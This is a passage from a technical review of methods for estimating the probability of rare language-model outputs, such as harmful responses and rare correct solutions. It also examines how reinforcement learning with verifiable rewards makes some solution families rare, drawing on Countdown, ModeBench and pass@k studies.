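A direct sample of the same size would miss A in about 84% of runs. The best ensemble rarely missed it, but the standard deviation of its estimates was about 1.6 times q. Two methods that learn a proposal distribution had larger standard deviations, equivalent to gains of about 0.5 and 0.6. Liu and colleagues compare the average estimates with a reference value of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, which comes from only 13 hits in about a million direct samples, so differences of a few per cent between the methods mean little.

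When the harm score alone was the coordinate, nearly all the final outputs were in A, but the estimate was less precise than one from direct sampling, probably because many of these outputs were continuations of the same few beginnings. The effective sample size was about 750 for both this coordinate and the better ones, so it did not reveal the problem.

The model, prompt and event were the same in every row, so the poor result with harm scores doesn't indicate a separate mode. The gains of about two suggest that some of the rise in V is gradual and visible in the representations. This evidence is weak because the gains are modest and come from a few dozen noisy runs on one prompt.

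Liu and colleagues estimated the chance that Llama-3.1-8B responds harmfully to requests from a safety benchmark, using 1,024 particles per run. The coordinate that began with representations had errors of 14%, 16% and 26% in three categories, compared with 32%, 46% and 61% for the harm score alone. But these events were not very rare, with probabilities of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. Comparing the spread of the estimates with that of direct sampling gives rough gains of 0.9, 0.6 and 5 for the better coordinate. With only five runs per category, each figure could be wrong by a factor of several. The rarest event had the largest gain, as expected if V rises gradually, but there is too little data to establish a pattern.

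### The ideal coordinate contains the answer

If V were the coordinate, every group could contain particles with nearly the same chance of success. Yang and colleagues object that this is circular, because V before the first token is q, the unknown probability. Computing V exactly means adding up the probabilities of all successful continuations. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ outputs of ten tokens. Training another model to predict V is also difficult, because ordinary samples contain few successes to learn from.

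The objection rules out only a perfect coordinate, and an imperfect one can still be useful. In the example with 1,000 particles, the coordinate only had to separate promising beginnings from the others, and didn't have to give their V of 1/1,000. But the variance formula also contains V, so the objection still limits how well anyone can check a coordinate.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the event should be defined separately from the signal that guides the search. For example, it may be clear whether an agent deleted important data, even though no natural score measures progress towards deletion. The guide could be a simpler, necessary condition, such as issuing a delete command. This condition may include many harmless outputs, but it should not exclude a substantial part of the harmful ones.

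### A learned proposal

The Iterative Unalignment method trains a modified copy of the model to produce the event more often. It then uses *importance sampling*, which draws outputs from the modified model p′ and gives each output x the weight p(x)/p′(x) to correct for the change. The estimate of q is the average weight, with outputs outside A counted as zero. This estimate is unbiased as long as p′ can produce every output in A that p can.

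Let h be the probability of A under p′. With N samples, the variance of the estimate divided by q² is

(1 − h + D) / (hN)

where D measures how uneven the weights are within A. It is zero if p′ raises the probability of every output in A by the same factor. A good proposal therefore needs both a large h and a small D. Training rewards the guide signal, which raises h, and penalises departures from the base model, which helps keep D small. The penalty becomes stronger when the observed weights are too uneven.

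Most of the tests used harmless events whose probabilities Yang and colleagues could check, such as a particular token appearing in the output. The table shows how many samples GPT-2 Small needed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the reference. The last column compares total computing time, including time spent training the proposal.

| Event | q | Direct samples | Proposal samples | Overall gain |
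|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, output length 10 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 |
| One token, output length 50 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 |
| Three tokens in order, length 10 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
| Three tokens in any order, length 10 | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Three common tokens in any order, length 10 | 0.0066 | 455 | 256 | 0.007 |

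For 60 one-token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, 128 samples from a trained proposal put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true probability, on average. The method was less efficient when three tokens could appear in any order, because the proposal then has to cover six orders. For common events, training the proposal takes far longer than direct sampling.

In another test, a classifier scored the output for profanity. At the strictest threshold, the estimate took 64 proposal samples for GPT-2 Small instead of about 35,000 direct ones, and 384 for the larger Gemma-2 instead of about 47,000. These counts leave out training.

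### What the one-token events show

The reference probabilities come from ordinary outputs of the model. At every position, the model gives the target token some probability, whether or not it writes that token. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate of q. For the rarest event at length 50, with q ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹, about a million outputs gave a standard error of 0.74%.

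At that rate, about 5,600 outputs would give a standard error of 10%, far fewer than the 38,400 that Yang and colleagues used to train each proposal. They left this shortcut out of the comparison because most real failures have no such formula.

The small standard error is also evidence that the event is mostly a separate mode, reached from ordinary text by one very unlikely token. If most of the measured probability had come from a few outputs in which the token became likely, the sums would have varied much more. The error implies that over half of the measured probability came from outputs where the token's total chance of appearing was below one in two million.

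This would explain why two gradual methods did badly on one-token events. In one comparison, Yang and colleagues ran Dorman and colleagues' suffix-resampling chains on five tokens, with 1.38 times the computing budget of the learned proposal. The chains gave reasonable estimates for the two most common tokens (probabilities 6 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵). They never produced the three rarer ones (probabilities from 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ down to 1.4 × 10⁻⁸), even though they could pass the usual Gelman–Rubin convergence check. The learned proposal's estimates were within about 36% of the reference values for all five.

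Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to the chains' local changes to the text, which make isolated modes hard to find. But the chains were also only weakly biased towards the event. Their score was the target token's average log-probability over ten positions, and λ never exceeded 1. If the token became ten million times as likely at one position, the tilted distribution would favour that text by a factor of at most about five. The failure is therefore consistent with a separate mode but does not establish one by itself.

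The other gradual method was a version of sequential Monte Carlo that looked two tokens ahead to choose which particles to copy. On ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, its average efficiency was 0.87 times that of direct sampling. Copying concentrated the particles on a few beginnings, which would help little if the target token was still very unlikely after each of them.

The learned proposal's success is not evidence of a gradual route either, because its guide signal specifies the target token. Training can therefore raise that token's probability directly, even if no sample has ever contained it. This is similar to submitting every possible token to a verifier on the branch prompt. If a harmful behaviour could begin in many unknown ways, nobody could specify the decisive token in advance.

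### Adaptive splitting when the input varies

Parulekar and Liu apply adaptive multilevel splitting, which works through a series of rising score levels, to a problem that Wu and Hilton introduced in 2024. The score is the target token's margin, which is its logit (the model's raw score for it) minus the highest logit of any other token. The event occurs when the margin is above zero. If a model always writes its top token, the output shows only whether the event occurred, but the margin provides the intermediate levels that splitting needs.

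The method changes the model's internal activations just before the last step that turns them into token scores. It starts with activations from ordinary inputs and, at each level, moves copies of them slightly with Metropolis–Hastings steps. The steps follow a probability distribution fitted to ordinary activations, which keeps the copies close to typical values. The method therefore estimates the event's probability under the fitted distribution, and any mismatch between that distribution and the real activations carries over to the estimate.

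The tests covered 256 tokens on each of eight input distributions, with models of one, two and four layers. The tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Two of Wu and Hilton's estimators search for inputs that produce the target token, then use importance sampling to correct for oversampling them. For the rarest tokens, they often found no such inputs and returned zero. A third estimator splits each activation into a part that makes the target token more likely and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder as if the two were independent. This avoids estimates of zero but tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The third estimator was closer to the truth on average, though its errors varied more from token to token.

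These results show that the same event can be hard to reach by editing text but accessible through small changes in activations. They don't show that the successful inputs form a rare tail in the space of texts, because the intermediate activations may not correspond to any real input.

### Choosing how to score the estimates

The estimators' ranking depends on how one scores their errors. Squared relative error can be misleading because it is only 1 for an estimate of zero but 81 for an estimate ten times too high. An estimator that almost always misses A can therefore look better than one that sometimes overestimates its probability. Yang and colleagues avoid this by measuring errors in powers of ten and counting an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

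Parulekar and Liu want a finite penalty for zero, so that estimators that sometimes return it can be compared with the others. For a true probability q and an estimate q̂, their loss is

q^(a−2) × ∫ from q to q̂ of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−a) dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at q̂ = 0. The factor in front makes the loss from a tenfold error about the same at q = 10⁻⁹ as at q = 10⁻⁵. The number a sets how heavily the loss penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. At a = 1.5, a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate give about the same loss. At a = 2, the underestimate gives about 4.8 times as much loss as the overestimate. The loss is also *proper*, meaning that when q is uncertain, reporting its mean minimises the expected loss.

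At a = 1.5, splitting beat all of Wu and Hilton's estimators on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the best of them on the two-layer model. At a = 2, the estimator that recombines activations did better, because its errors are usually overestimates. Safety auditors might prefer it for that reason, although too many false alarms can waste their time.

The reference values are also uncertain. They come from about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution, so an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times.

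### Confident underestimates

The most serious errors may not show up in the results. Suppose q is 10⁻⁶, with 40% of that probability in one region of A and 60% in another. A learned proposal samples from the first region half the time, with outputs in the right proportions, but samples from the second only once in a billion draws. A run of 10,000 samples will almost certainly miss the second region and give an estimate of about 4 × 10⁻⁷. This estimate is 60% too low, even though its apparent standard error is only 1%.

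In this example, D in the variance formula for importance sampling is about 180 million, but an estimate of D from the samples in a typical run would be zero. About one run in 100,000 would include a sample from the second region and give an estimate of q some 60,000 times too high. These rare runs make the average correct, so the method is unbiased even though nearly every run underestimates q. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Their training penalty discourages concentration on a few outputs, but a region that is never sampled affects neither the penalty nor the effective sample size.

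Liu and colleagues show a related failure when the definition of harm changes after sampling. For one story prompt, they lowered the toxicity score threshold from 5 to 3, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Estimates from two learned proposals had been within 8% of the reference for the original event. Reusing their samples for the wider event gave estimates about 60% too low, because the proposals had concentrated on outputs above the old threshold. The weighted ensembles had errors of 1% to 14%.

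Weighted ensembles sample from the base model, but like sequential Monte Carlo, they can still miss a separate mode. The estimate then includes only the probability of the rest of A. Even with 14,336 particles, a run would miss the good opening on the branch prompt 98.6% of the time.

Even the reference for the one-token events could have this problem. A type of beginning with a probability of 10⁻⁸ would be absent from a million outputs 99% of the time. If the sample missed it and it almost always led to the target token, the true probability of the rarest event at length 50 would be more than three times the estimate of 4 × 10⁻⁹, and the standard error of 0.74% would not reflect this.

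Repeating a run is not a reliable check either, because repeated runs can give similar but wrong estimates. Parulekar and Liu's splitting method greatly underestimated some probabilities, most visibly on one of the eight input distributions, yet repeated runs for the same token varied little compared with the differences in error between tokens. Parulekar and Liu traced the errors to the tails of the fitted activation distribution rather than to slow mixing.

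## Solution families that reinforcement learning makes rare

If good outputs require one unlikely choice, someone who knows that choice can write it into the output and count how often the model then succeeds. Zhou and Li ran this test on Countdown number puzzles, where a solver can supply openings that the model never writes by itself.

Their models had gone through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B for 275 steps with the standard algorithm PPO and tested it on 150 problems with three or four numbers. The last column of the table gives the average share of a problem's valid solutions that appeared in 320 samples.

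| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

The untrained model followed the required answer format in under 3% of its outputs, so Zhou and Li use step 50 as their reference. Between steps 50 and 275, a single sample became over five times as likely to be correct, but the number of different solutions the model found fell to a third. On the 58 problems that the model solved at both steps, the share of solutions found fell from 56% to 29%, so harder problems dropping out cannot explain all of the decline. A public series of models trained with GRPO narrowed similarly.

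A family of solutions can disappear because the model no longer starts solutions of that kind or because it can no longer finish them.

### Completion rates after a supplied opening

To separate the two, Zhou and Li gave the model a family's first number and operation, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let it write the rest. They tested up to two families per problem. The table shows how often the continuation reached a valid solution in the chosen family, and the last column shows how often it reached one in any family.

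| Text supplied | Chosen family, step 50 | Chosen family, step 275 | Any family, step 275 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opening | 0.9% | 1.8% | 6.0% |
| First number and operation | 11.3% | 21.2% | 26.1% |
| Completed first calculation | 10.2% | 27.6% | 32.9% |

At step 275, starting from the short opening made the model about twelve times as likely to succeed in the chosen family. Choosing the remaining arithmetic at random would have succeeded about 7% of the time, so the model did more than guess. It also finished from the same openings more often at step 275 than at step 50, so it had become better at completing these solutions even as it became less likely to start them on its own.

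In a related test, the supplied text followed a failed attempt. The model then succeeded 21.1% of the time when the text was a completed calculation, 2.3% when it was a generic plan, and 1.5% when it was either an invitation to try again or the first number alone. Zhou and Li avoided openings copied from the model's own successful outputs because these often contain the whole solution. When the model continued from a successful output cut off just after the first operation in the answer, it succeeded 99.9% of the time.

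The twelvefold rise probably overstates the effect. Each opening followed a restatement of the problem, and with the restatement alone the model solved only 6.0% of problems by any route, compared with 28.5% in ordinary sampling. Some of the gain may come from the opening undoing harm that the restatement caused. In the GRPO series, where accuracy without an opening matched ordinary accuracy, the opening raised success in the chosen family only from 10.4% to 18.8%, and success by any route fell from 43.4% to 35.4%.

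### Why easy completion is evidence of a separate mode

A language model's next-token probabilities depend only on the text so far, regardless of who wrote it. We can therefore estimate the prefix value V after an opening directly, by supplying the opening and measuring how often the model completes a solution in the family. If V is tiny before the opening and large after it, the family is a separate mode, and this test requires no assumptions about clusters or reward scores.

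The clearest case is the 28 families that the model entered at least 5% of the time at step 50 but never in 320 ordinary samples at step 275. Let A be the valid solutions in one such family. With zero entries in 320 samples, q is below 0.93% at 95% confidence. After the opening, the model reached A 52.9% of the time on average. For a family with that average rate, the opening raises V at least 57-fold and everything else raises it less than twofold, so the opening accounts for at least 86% of the total rise on a log scale.

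Other families were harder to finish. Among 276 that the model never entered, drawn from a separate pool of problems, the average completion rate after an opening was 8.7%. Zhou and Li call recoverability "graded rather than binary". It also varied with problem length. In the main test, the rate on the 82 problems with four numbers was 4.9%, so even after the opening, the probability of finishing would have to rise about twentyfold to reach 100%. The overall average of 21.2% then implies a rate of about 41% on the problems with three numbers. Many of the four-number families may be mixed cases, in which an unlikely opening is followed by other difficult steps.

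It is less certain how rare the openings are. In a larger sample, 337 families were absent from the first 512 outputs, and 336 of them were also absent from the next 512. The other family made up at most 2% of the second 512, so the average frequency of the 337 families there was below one in 10,000. Zhou and Li also computed the probability of fixed texts written by the solver. Between steps 25 and 275, the opening (the text before the first operation) became about 4,900 times less probable and the rest about 21 times less probable, so the opening accounts for 74% of the fall in log-probability. These figures are for exact wordings, and a model can begin a solution from the same family with other words.

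These families are rare only in the trained model. At step 50, the 28 families had access of at least 5% and a completion rate of 47.5%, so the opening could raise V by a factor of at most about 20. Training turned these fairly ordinary alternatives into separate modes. The results do not show that the untrained model had separate modes, and its badly formatted answers make that hard to measure.

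The same test is less informative on longer problems. For GSM8K problems, Zhou and Li collected first calculations that Qwen2.5-7B had used but that its trained version did not use in 64 samples. When given one of these calculations, the trained version reached the right final answer 85% of the time. But it could take any route after that first step, and it often solves such problems anyway. Zero uses in 64 samples is also consistent with a probability of up to 4.6%, which is not especially low.

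### Openings grafted into failed attempts

For 33 problems, the model found a solution at step 50 but none at step 275, even with 2,048 samples per problem. Here A can include every correct answer, whatever its family. Zhou and Li took failed outputs from the step-275 model, cut them where the model was about to try again, and added an opening.

| Text added after the failed attempt | Valid solution in the chosen family | Any valid solution |
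|---|---|---|
| Opening of a valid solution | 17.6% | 22.7% |
| Opening that leads to no solution | 0% | 6.9% |
| Nothing | 0% | 11.7% |

The useful opening clearly changed which solutions the model found. But cutting the output at a retry point and adding nothing gave a success rate of 11.7% on problems where ordinary sampling had found no solution. A likely reason is that none of the ordinary outputs for these problems contained an answer the checker could read. The model may have needed to reach a point from which it would finish and format an answer, as well as choose the right family. The grafts therefore show that a small change to the output could lead to success, but not that a missing opening was the only obstacle.

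### How training makes a family rare

Policy-gradient training, the type used here, learns from outputs the model has just sampled. In Zhou and Li's simplified analysis, the push towards a family is

access × (execution − average execution)

where the average covers all families, weighted by access. Suppose the model finishes one family 50% of the time, against an average of 30%. If it enters that family 5% of the time, the push is 0.01. If access has already fallen to one in 100,000, the push is 0.000002, or 5,000 times weaker. A family that did badly early in training can therefore stay rare after the model has become good at finishing it.

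KL-regularised training would, at its optimum, preserve the relative probabilities of equally rewarded outputs. The PPO run had no KL penalty, so nothing in its objective kept the families near their original proportions.

A model can learn to solve the puzzles without this loss. Zhou and Li trained another model by supervised learning on four solutions per problem, and it found 70.9% of solutions with a pass@1 of 33.3%. The final GRPO model had a higher pass@1, 42.9%, but found 26.8% of solutions. When Zhou and Li continued training the supervised model with GRPO, the entropy of its outputs fell very low.

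Sampling can recover some of the lost families if there is a list of possible openings. Zhou and Li divided attempts equally among the openings that could lead to a solution. At step 275 of training, this raised the share of problems solved by 14.8 percentage points over ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens. At step 50, when the model could reach more families, it gave no significant gain. Most other tasks have no such list.

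### Counting correct modes in ModeBench

Countdown is a single, very short task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduced ModeBench, which measures the same narrowing on Countdown, graph colouring, Python, algebra and planning with a list of ingredients. A program checks each answer and labels every correct one with its mode, such as a particular colouring or sequence of algebraic steps, regardless of wording.

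The main measure is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem belong to different modes. If s_c is the share of correct answers in mode c, this is

1 − Σ s_c²

The measure is 0.5 for two equally common modes and 0.18 for a 90–10 split. It does not rise just because a model becomes more accurate, but it changes little when a rare mode becomes much rarer. If a mode's share falls from 1% to one in a million, the measure only drops from 0.02 to almost zero. It also does not show whether reaching a missing mode takes one unlikely choice or many.

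On Qwen2.5-3B, diversity fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across three training objectives and all five tasks. In the sharpest case, the number of Python problems the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 before training to as few as 22 afterwards.

Recent commercial models also produce few distinct solutions, though without access to their earlier versions, nobody can tell how much of this comes from RLVR. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured the graph correctly in all 1,024 attempts at 128 harder problems, but its eight attempts at each problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. On Python problems with several hundred known modes, about 500 attempts found between one and four. A mode absent from 512 samples could still have a probability of up to 0.6%.

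To preserve variety, d'Aliberti and colleagues store one correct example of each mode that appears during training, then keep training on all the stored examples equally. The model therefore trains as much on a mode that appeared once as on one that appeared a hundred times. On graph colouring at the second difficulty level, the effective number of modes, which gives little weight to rarely used ones, rose from 1.04 to 1.55 with one objective and from 1.13 to 1.48 with another. Average accuracy across the tasks also improved.

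The equal weighting seems to matter, because replaying modes in proportion to how often they had appeared preserved fewer of them than equal weighting did, with about the same overall accuracy. The paper's main reported gain, a 90% rise in pass@8, is less informative because it compares replay under one objective with no replay under another.

Like the MARA reward, replay can help only modes that appear in the training samples. Each problem got 16 samples in each of eight passes, or 128 in total. If probabilities stayed constant, a mode with a 1% chance per sample would appear at least once 72% of the time, and a mode with a one-in-a-million chance only 0.013% of the time. Replay can therefore keep a common mode from becoming rare, but it is a poor way to find modes that are already rare.

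### Small changes at many tokens

Training might also do the opposite and make a rare good output common. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this in single tokens. They took answers to competition mathematics problems from trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B and compared the next-token probabilities at every position before and after training.

The difference was close to zero at more than 83% of positions after training with an algorithm called DAPO, and at more than 98% with the more conservative SimpleRL recipe. Meng and colleagues found that where positions had changed strongly, the trained model's most likely token was usually one that was already plausible before training. Its original probability was below 0.01 at only about 5% of these positions under DAPO, and at almost none under SimpleRL.

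Meng and colleagues measured the combined effect of these choices by letting the original model write, but drawing the next token from the trained model wherever the two differed strongly. With DAPO, changing an average of 280 tokens per answer raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to over 44%. With SimpleRL, changing 38 tokens raised it from 8% to over 25%, about the trained model's own level. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of changed tokens. This could mean that progress on each problem was gradual, but the average over problems would also rise smoothly if each answer had one decisive token at a different place.

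An output can go from very rare to common without any unlikely token becoming likely. On the graded prompt, for example, if training raised the probability of each of the twenty right choices from 0.5 to 0.95, the chance of getting them all right would rise from about one in a million to 36%. Each choice would count as strongly changed by the study's threshold, but none would have started with a probability near 0.01.

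The 5% figure does not exclude separate modes either. If an answer had 200 strongly changed positions, 5% of them would be ten tokens, and a separate mode requires only one. The threshold also does not distinguish a token with a probability of 0.009 from one with a probability of 10⁻⁶, although the second would hardly ever appear in training samples, so RLVR could seldom reward it.

### Problems with no success in eight samples

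Training runs often draw only a few samples per problem, and a problem with no successes can look unsolvable. If the model draws eight independent samples and each succeeds with probability q, all eight fail with probability (1 − q)⁸. Setting this to 0.05 gives q ≈ 0.31, so at 95% confidence, the success rate could be as high as 31% even after eight failures. Solving such a problem after training is therefore weak evidence of a new ability.

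Failing a problem in all eight samples is often just bad luck. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 22.4% of problems from the olympiad-level Omni-MATH test within four samples, 39.2% within 16 and 69.1% within 256. The figure for eight samples must lie between the first two, so between 49% and 60% of the problems unsolved after eight samples would be solved by the 256th without any training.

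GRPO compares rewards within a group of samples for the same problem, so a group with only failures gives no direct signal. In groups of eight, all the samples fail 92% of the time when q = 1% and 98% of the time when q = 0.2%. Updates from other problems still change the same parameters and may make the rare success rarer. Zhou argues that this is why pass@k can fall at large k while pass@1 rises.

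GRPO raised pass@1 from 10.2% to 25.1% but lowered pass@256 only from 69.1% to 68.3%, a change about as large as the variation between training runs. According to Zhou, the losses were concentrated in problems where q was originally between about 0.2% and 10%. Pass@256 on this group fell by 39 percentage points. The size of this drop is doubtful, however, because the paper's tables list an average of 654 lost problems in this group but only 201 across all groups.

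Zhou's remedy is to train on the reward only for problems that the original model solves at least once in eight samples. For other problems, a penalty keeps the model close to its original distribution. Pass@256 rose to 73.0% and pass@1 to 29.0%. The rule also applies the penalty to many problems that the original model can sometimes solve, since at q = 5% all eight samples fail about two times out of three. But a mistaken penalty does less harm than losing a rare solution.

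Zhou explains the losses with a model in which each problem has one correct mode and one incorrect mode. The experiments do not test this assumption, and groups of eight would miss a rare tail as often as a separate mode with the same q.

### Sharpening or discovery

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR adds new solutions or only makes existing ones more frequent. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) say in *SAGE* that most earlier evidence supports the second view, often called sharpening. The usual sign is that pass@1 improves while pass@k at large k stays flat or falls. Zhou's results partly fit this view, because training produced almost no correct answers on problems that the original model had little chance of solving in 256 samples.

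Zhou and Li also cite studies that report expansion after longer training with more exploration, or when the evaluation checks the reasoning as well as the answer. Their own measurements may also show expansion in the OLMo-3 7B series, where average pass@64 on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 78.4% to 82.8% with RLVR and the variety of first calculations fell only slightly.

A higher pass@k does not by itself show that a model has discovered new solutions. In the Countdown run, pass@256 rose from 22.8% to 59.6% in the first 50 steps, but much of that gain could come from the model learning the answer format. A problem whose success rate rises from one in a thousand to one in fifty will also usually go from unsolved to solved at k = 64. Since a language model normally gives every string some probability, the dispute is partly about how improbable a solution must have been before training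 to count as new.

Lee and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that makes such a threshold explicit. According to the theorem, if a probability ε is too small for the training samples to detect, any correct output above ε after ordinary KL-regularised training was already above ε before it. The theorem cannot hold for the exact optimum, which raises the probability of every correct output by the same factor and so can lift one from just below ε to just above it. It therefore depends on the assumption that training never reinforces outputs it does not sample. That assumption could easily fail in the example of twenty choices, because a model could learn each choice from easier problems and then combine them on a harder one.

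SAGE changes the distribution that the KL penalty keeps the model close to, multiplying the original probabilities by a guide function that favours less explored outputs. Lee and colleagues prove that a guide can lift a correct output's probability above ε if it favours that output strongly enough. Raising the probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁴ requires a weight 100,000 times the average. Nobody knows in advance which outputs to favour, so the practical versions base the guide on randomness, surprising tokens or high entropy. Lee and colleagues report improvements in pass@1 and pass@256 on mathematics benchmarks. These metrics measure success within at most 256 samples, so they do not test whether SAGE finds much rarer solutions.

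Training is more likely to discover a solution in a rare tail than one in a separate mode. The parts of a rare-tail solution may all occur in ordinary training samples even if the complete solution never does. To reach a separate mode, training must sample its decisive opening, which is unlikely unless training on other problems raises that opening's probability. If the probability stays at 2 × 10⁻⁶ and training draws eight samples on each of 100 visits to the problem, the opening appears in only about one training run in 600.

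## How to test a single prompt

One can find out how a model reaches a rare good output by cutting the output at several points and letting the model continue from each. This procedure combines methods from separate papers, and nobody seems to have validated the combination, so its numbers are rules of thumb.

1. Fix the prompt, the sampling settings and the reward threshold that defines A.
2. Draw ordinary outputs until about ten of them fall in A.
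3. Cut each success at several points and generate many continuations from each cut. The share that falls in A estimates the prefix value V.
4. Calculate how much of the total rise in log V happens between each pair of neighbouring cuts.
5. Add cuts inside the interval with the largest share, and measure that share again with fresh continuations.
6. Check the result with a test of a different kind.

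### Obtaining successes

If q is one in 10,000, getting ten successes takes about 100,000 outputs. If N outputs contain no success, q is below about 3/N at 95% confidence, because (1 − 3/N)^N is about 0.05. The Wilson interval, which Dorman and colleagues use for direct samples, is two-sided and gives a slightly higher limit, about 3.8/N. With no successes to examine, the structure of A remains unknown.

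When the reward has intermediate values, a strongly tilted chain can find successes with less compute than ordinary sampling. But those successes may all descend from one text found by chance, whereas ordinary sampling draws successes independently and in proportion to their probability. If seven of ten independent successes have the same kind of profile, outputs of that kind probably hold about 70% of A's probability, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 93%.

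A solution can also come from a textbook or a stronger model. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models the first part of a stronger model's solution. As little as 20% of it clearly improved results on problems the weaker models had failed to solve. V was therefore measurable by that point, but the weaker model might never write such a beginning unaided, and its own rare successes might take a different approach. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) likewise distinguishes, for training, between succeeding after a supplied prefix and writing the prefix and then succeeding. The overall success rate also includes solutions that begin differently. A test on a borrowed solution therefore provides little information about the rest of A.

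### The prefix-value profile

Let V₀, V₁, …, V_m be the prefix values at successive cuts, with V₀ = q at the start and V_m = 1 at the end of a successful output. The share of the rise in interval j is

log(V_j / V_(j−1)) / log(1/q)

The shares add up to 1. Here are two invented successes with q = 0.0001, each cut into quarters.

| Profile | Start | One quarter | Half | Three quarters | End | Largest share |
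|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare branch | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Rare tail | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 |

In the first profile, V rises 3,000-fold in the second quarter, which accounts for 3.48 of the four powers of ten. In the second profile, V rises tenfold in each quarter.

V can also fall along the way. On problems from AIME 2024, Bachmann and colleagues classed only 15% to 45% of correct solutions as monotone, depending on the model. If V goes from 0.0001 to 0.1, back to 0.001 and then to 1, the shares are 0.75, −0.5 and 0.75, which counts the recovery as new progress. For a sampler that can return to an earlier cut, it makes more sense to credit each interval only with its rise above the highest V so far, which gives shares of 0.75, 0 and 0.25.

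The base model's token probabilities allow a quick check before any regeneration. A token with probability 0.01 can raise V by a factor of at most 100, so with q = 0.0001, only a token with probability 0.01 or less can supply half of the rise in log V. Finding such a token doesn't prove that a success has a rare branch, but if the success contains no such token, any rare branch it has must be a phrase of several tokens.

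### The committor and critical windows

Chemical physicists use a quantity almost the same as V, called the *committor*. For a molecule that can change from one stable shape to another, the committor of a configuration is the probability that the molecule, starting from that configuration, reaches the new shape before returning to the old one. *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) relates the logarithm of the committor to the best way of steering a system towards the rare event, which is one argument for measuring V in powers of ten.

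The analogy with physics is only partial. Physicists usually choose two states that each hold a large share of the probability, with an improbable region between them. *Computing Committor Functions for the Study of Rare Events Using Deep Learning* (2019) places the transition states where the committor is about 1/2. A rare text reaches that point too late for it to be informative. Both profiles in the table pass V = 1/2 in the last quarter, when only 8% of the rise in log V remains.

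*Critical windows* (2024) used that term for short stretches of image generation that determine some feature of the finished image. In *Blink of an eye* (2025), Li, Karan and Chen extended the idea to language models. They cut each output at a series of points, regenerated the rest 100 times from each point, and measured how often the original answer came back. They counted a jump of more than 0.5 in that fraction between neighbouring points as a critical window. On the MATH benchmark, 17% to 42% of outputs had such a window, depending on the model, and those outputs were less often correct.

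Li and colleagues also tried the method on a task where they knew the decisions in advance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to fill five blanks, each with one of two words, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja". The chance of getting the same answers again jumped exactly where the text first revealed each answer. This supports the procedure's cutting step, but the test covered two-way choices rather than a branch the model takes once in 10,000 runs.

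Their theorem is also weak for rare groups. It applies to a group of outputs that holds at most half of the probability, when the beginnings of outputs inside and outside the group are at least 1 − ε² apart. Regenerating from a cut then reproduces the group to within ε(1 + W/√2) in total variation distance, where W is the probability outside the group divided by the probability inside it. For q = 10⁻⁶, W is about a million, so an error below 0.1 requires ε to be about 10⁻⁷. Rare groups need such a small ε because, by Bayes' rule, even a beginning that is 10,000 times as common among successes as among failures raises V only from 10⁻⁶ to about 1%.

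*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* examines every position in an output. It tries each alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, generates 30 continuations, and fits a statistical model that detects abrupt changes in the distribution of final answers. With 30 questions per task, the share of outputs with at least one such change ranged from 0% on coin-flip puzzles to 63% on joining the last letters of names. The 5% cutoff excludes every rare branch. The method also starts from an ordinary output, and would need to start from a known success to be useful here.

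These studies look for large absolute changes, so they don't test for large proportional ones. The 0.5 rule would flag the last quarter of both invented profiles but miss the 3,000-fold rise to 0.3. Bachmann and colleagues found sharp rises in 36% to 62% of correct AIME 2024 solutions and inferred that a few key steps contain most of the difficulty. They may be right, but a climb that is even in powers of ten also ends in a sharp absolute rise, so their evidence is weaker than it looks.

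### Errors in the profile

Small values of V take many continuations to measure. Bachmann and colleagues used 128 per cut, and *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) used 16. If all of them fail, V could still be as high as 2.3% with 128 continuations or 17% with 16. These sample sizes are large enough for problems that a model solves fairly often, but too small for rare successes. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) describes the same difficulty for committors in climate models.

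An estimate based on h successful continuations has a relative error of about 1/√h. With ten successes at each end of an interval and q = 0.0001, the standard error of the interval's share is about 0.05. But getting ten successes from a cut where V = 0.0001 would take about 100,000 continuations.

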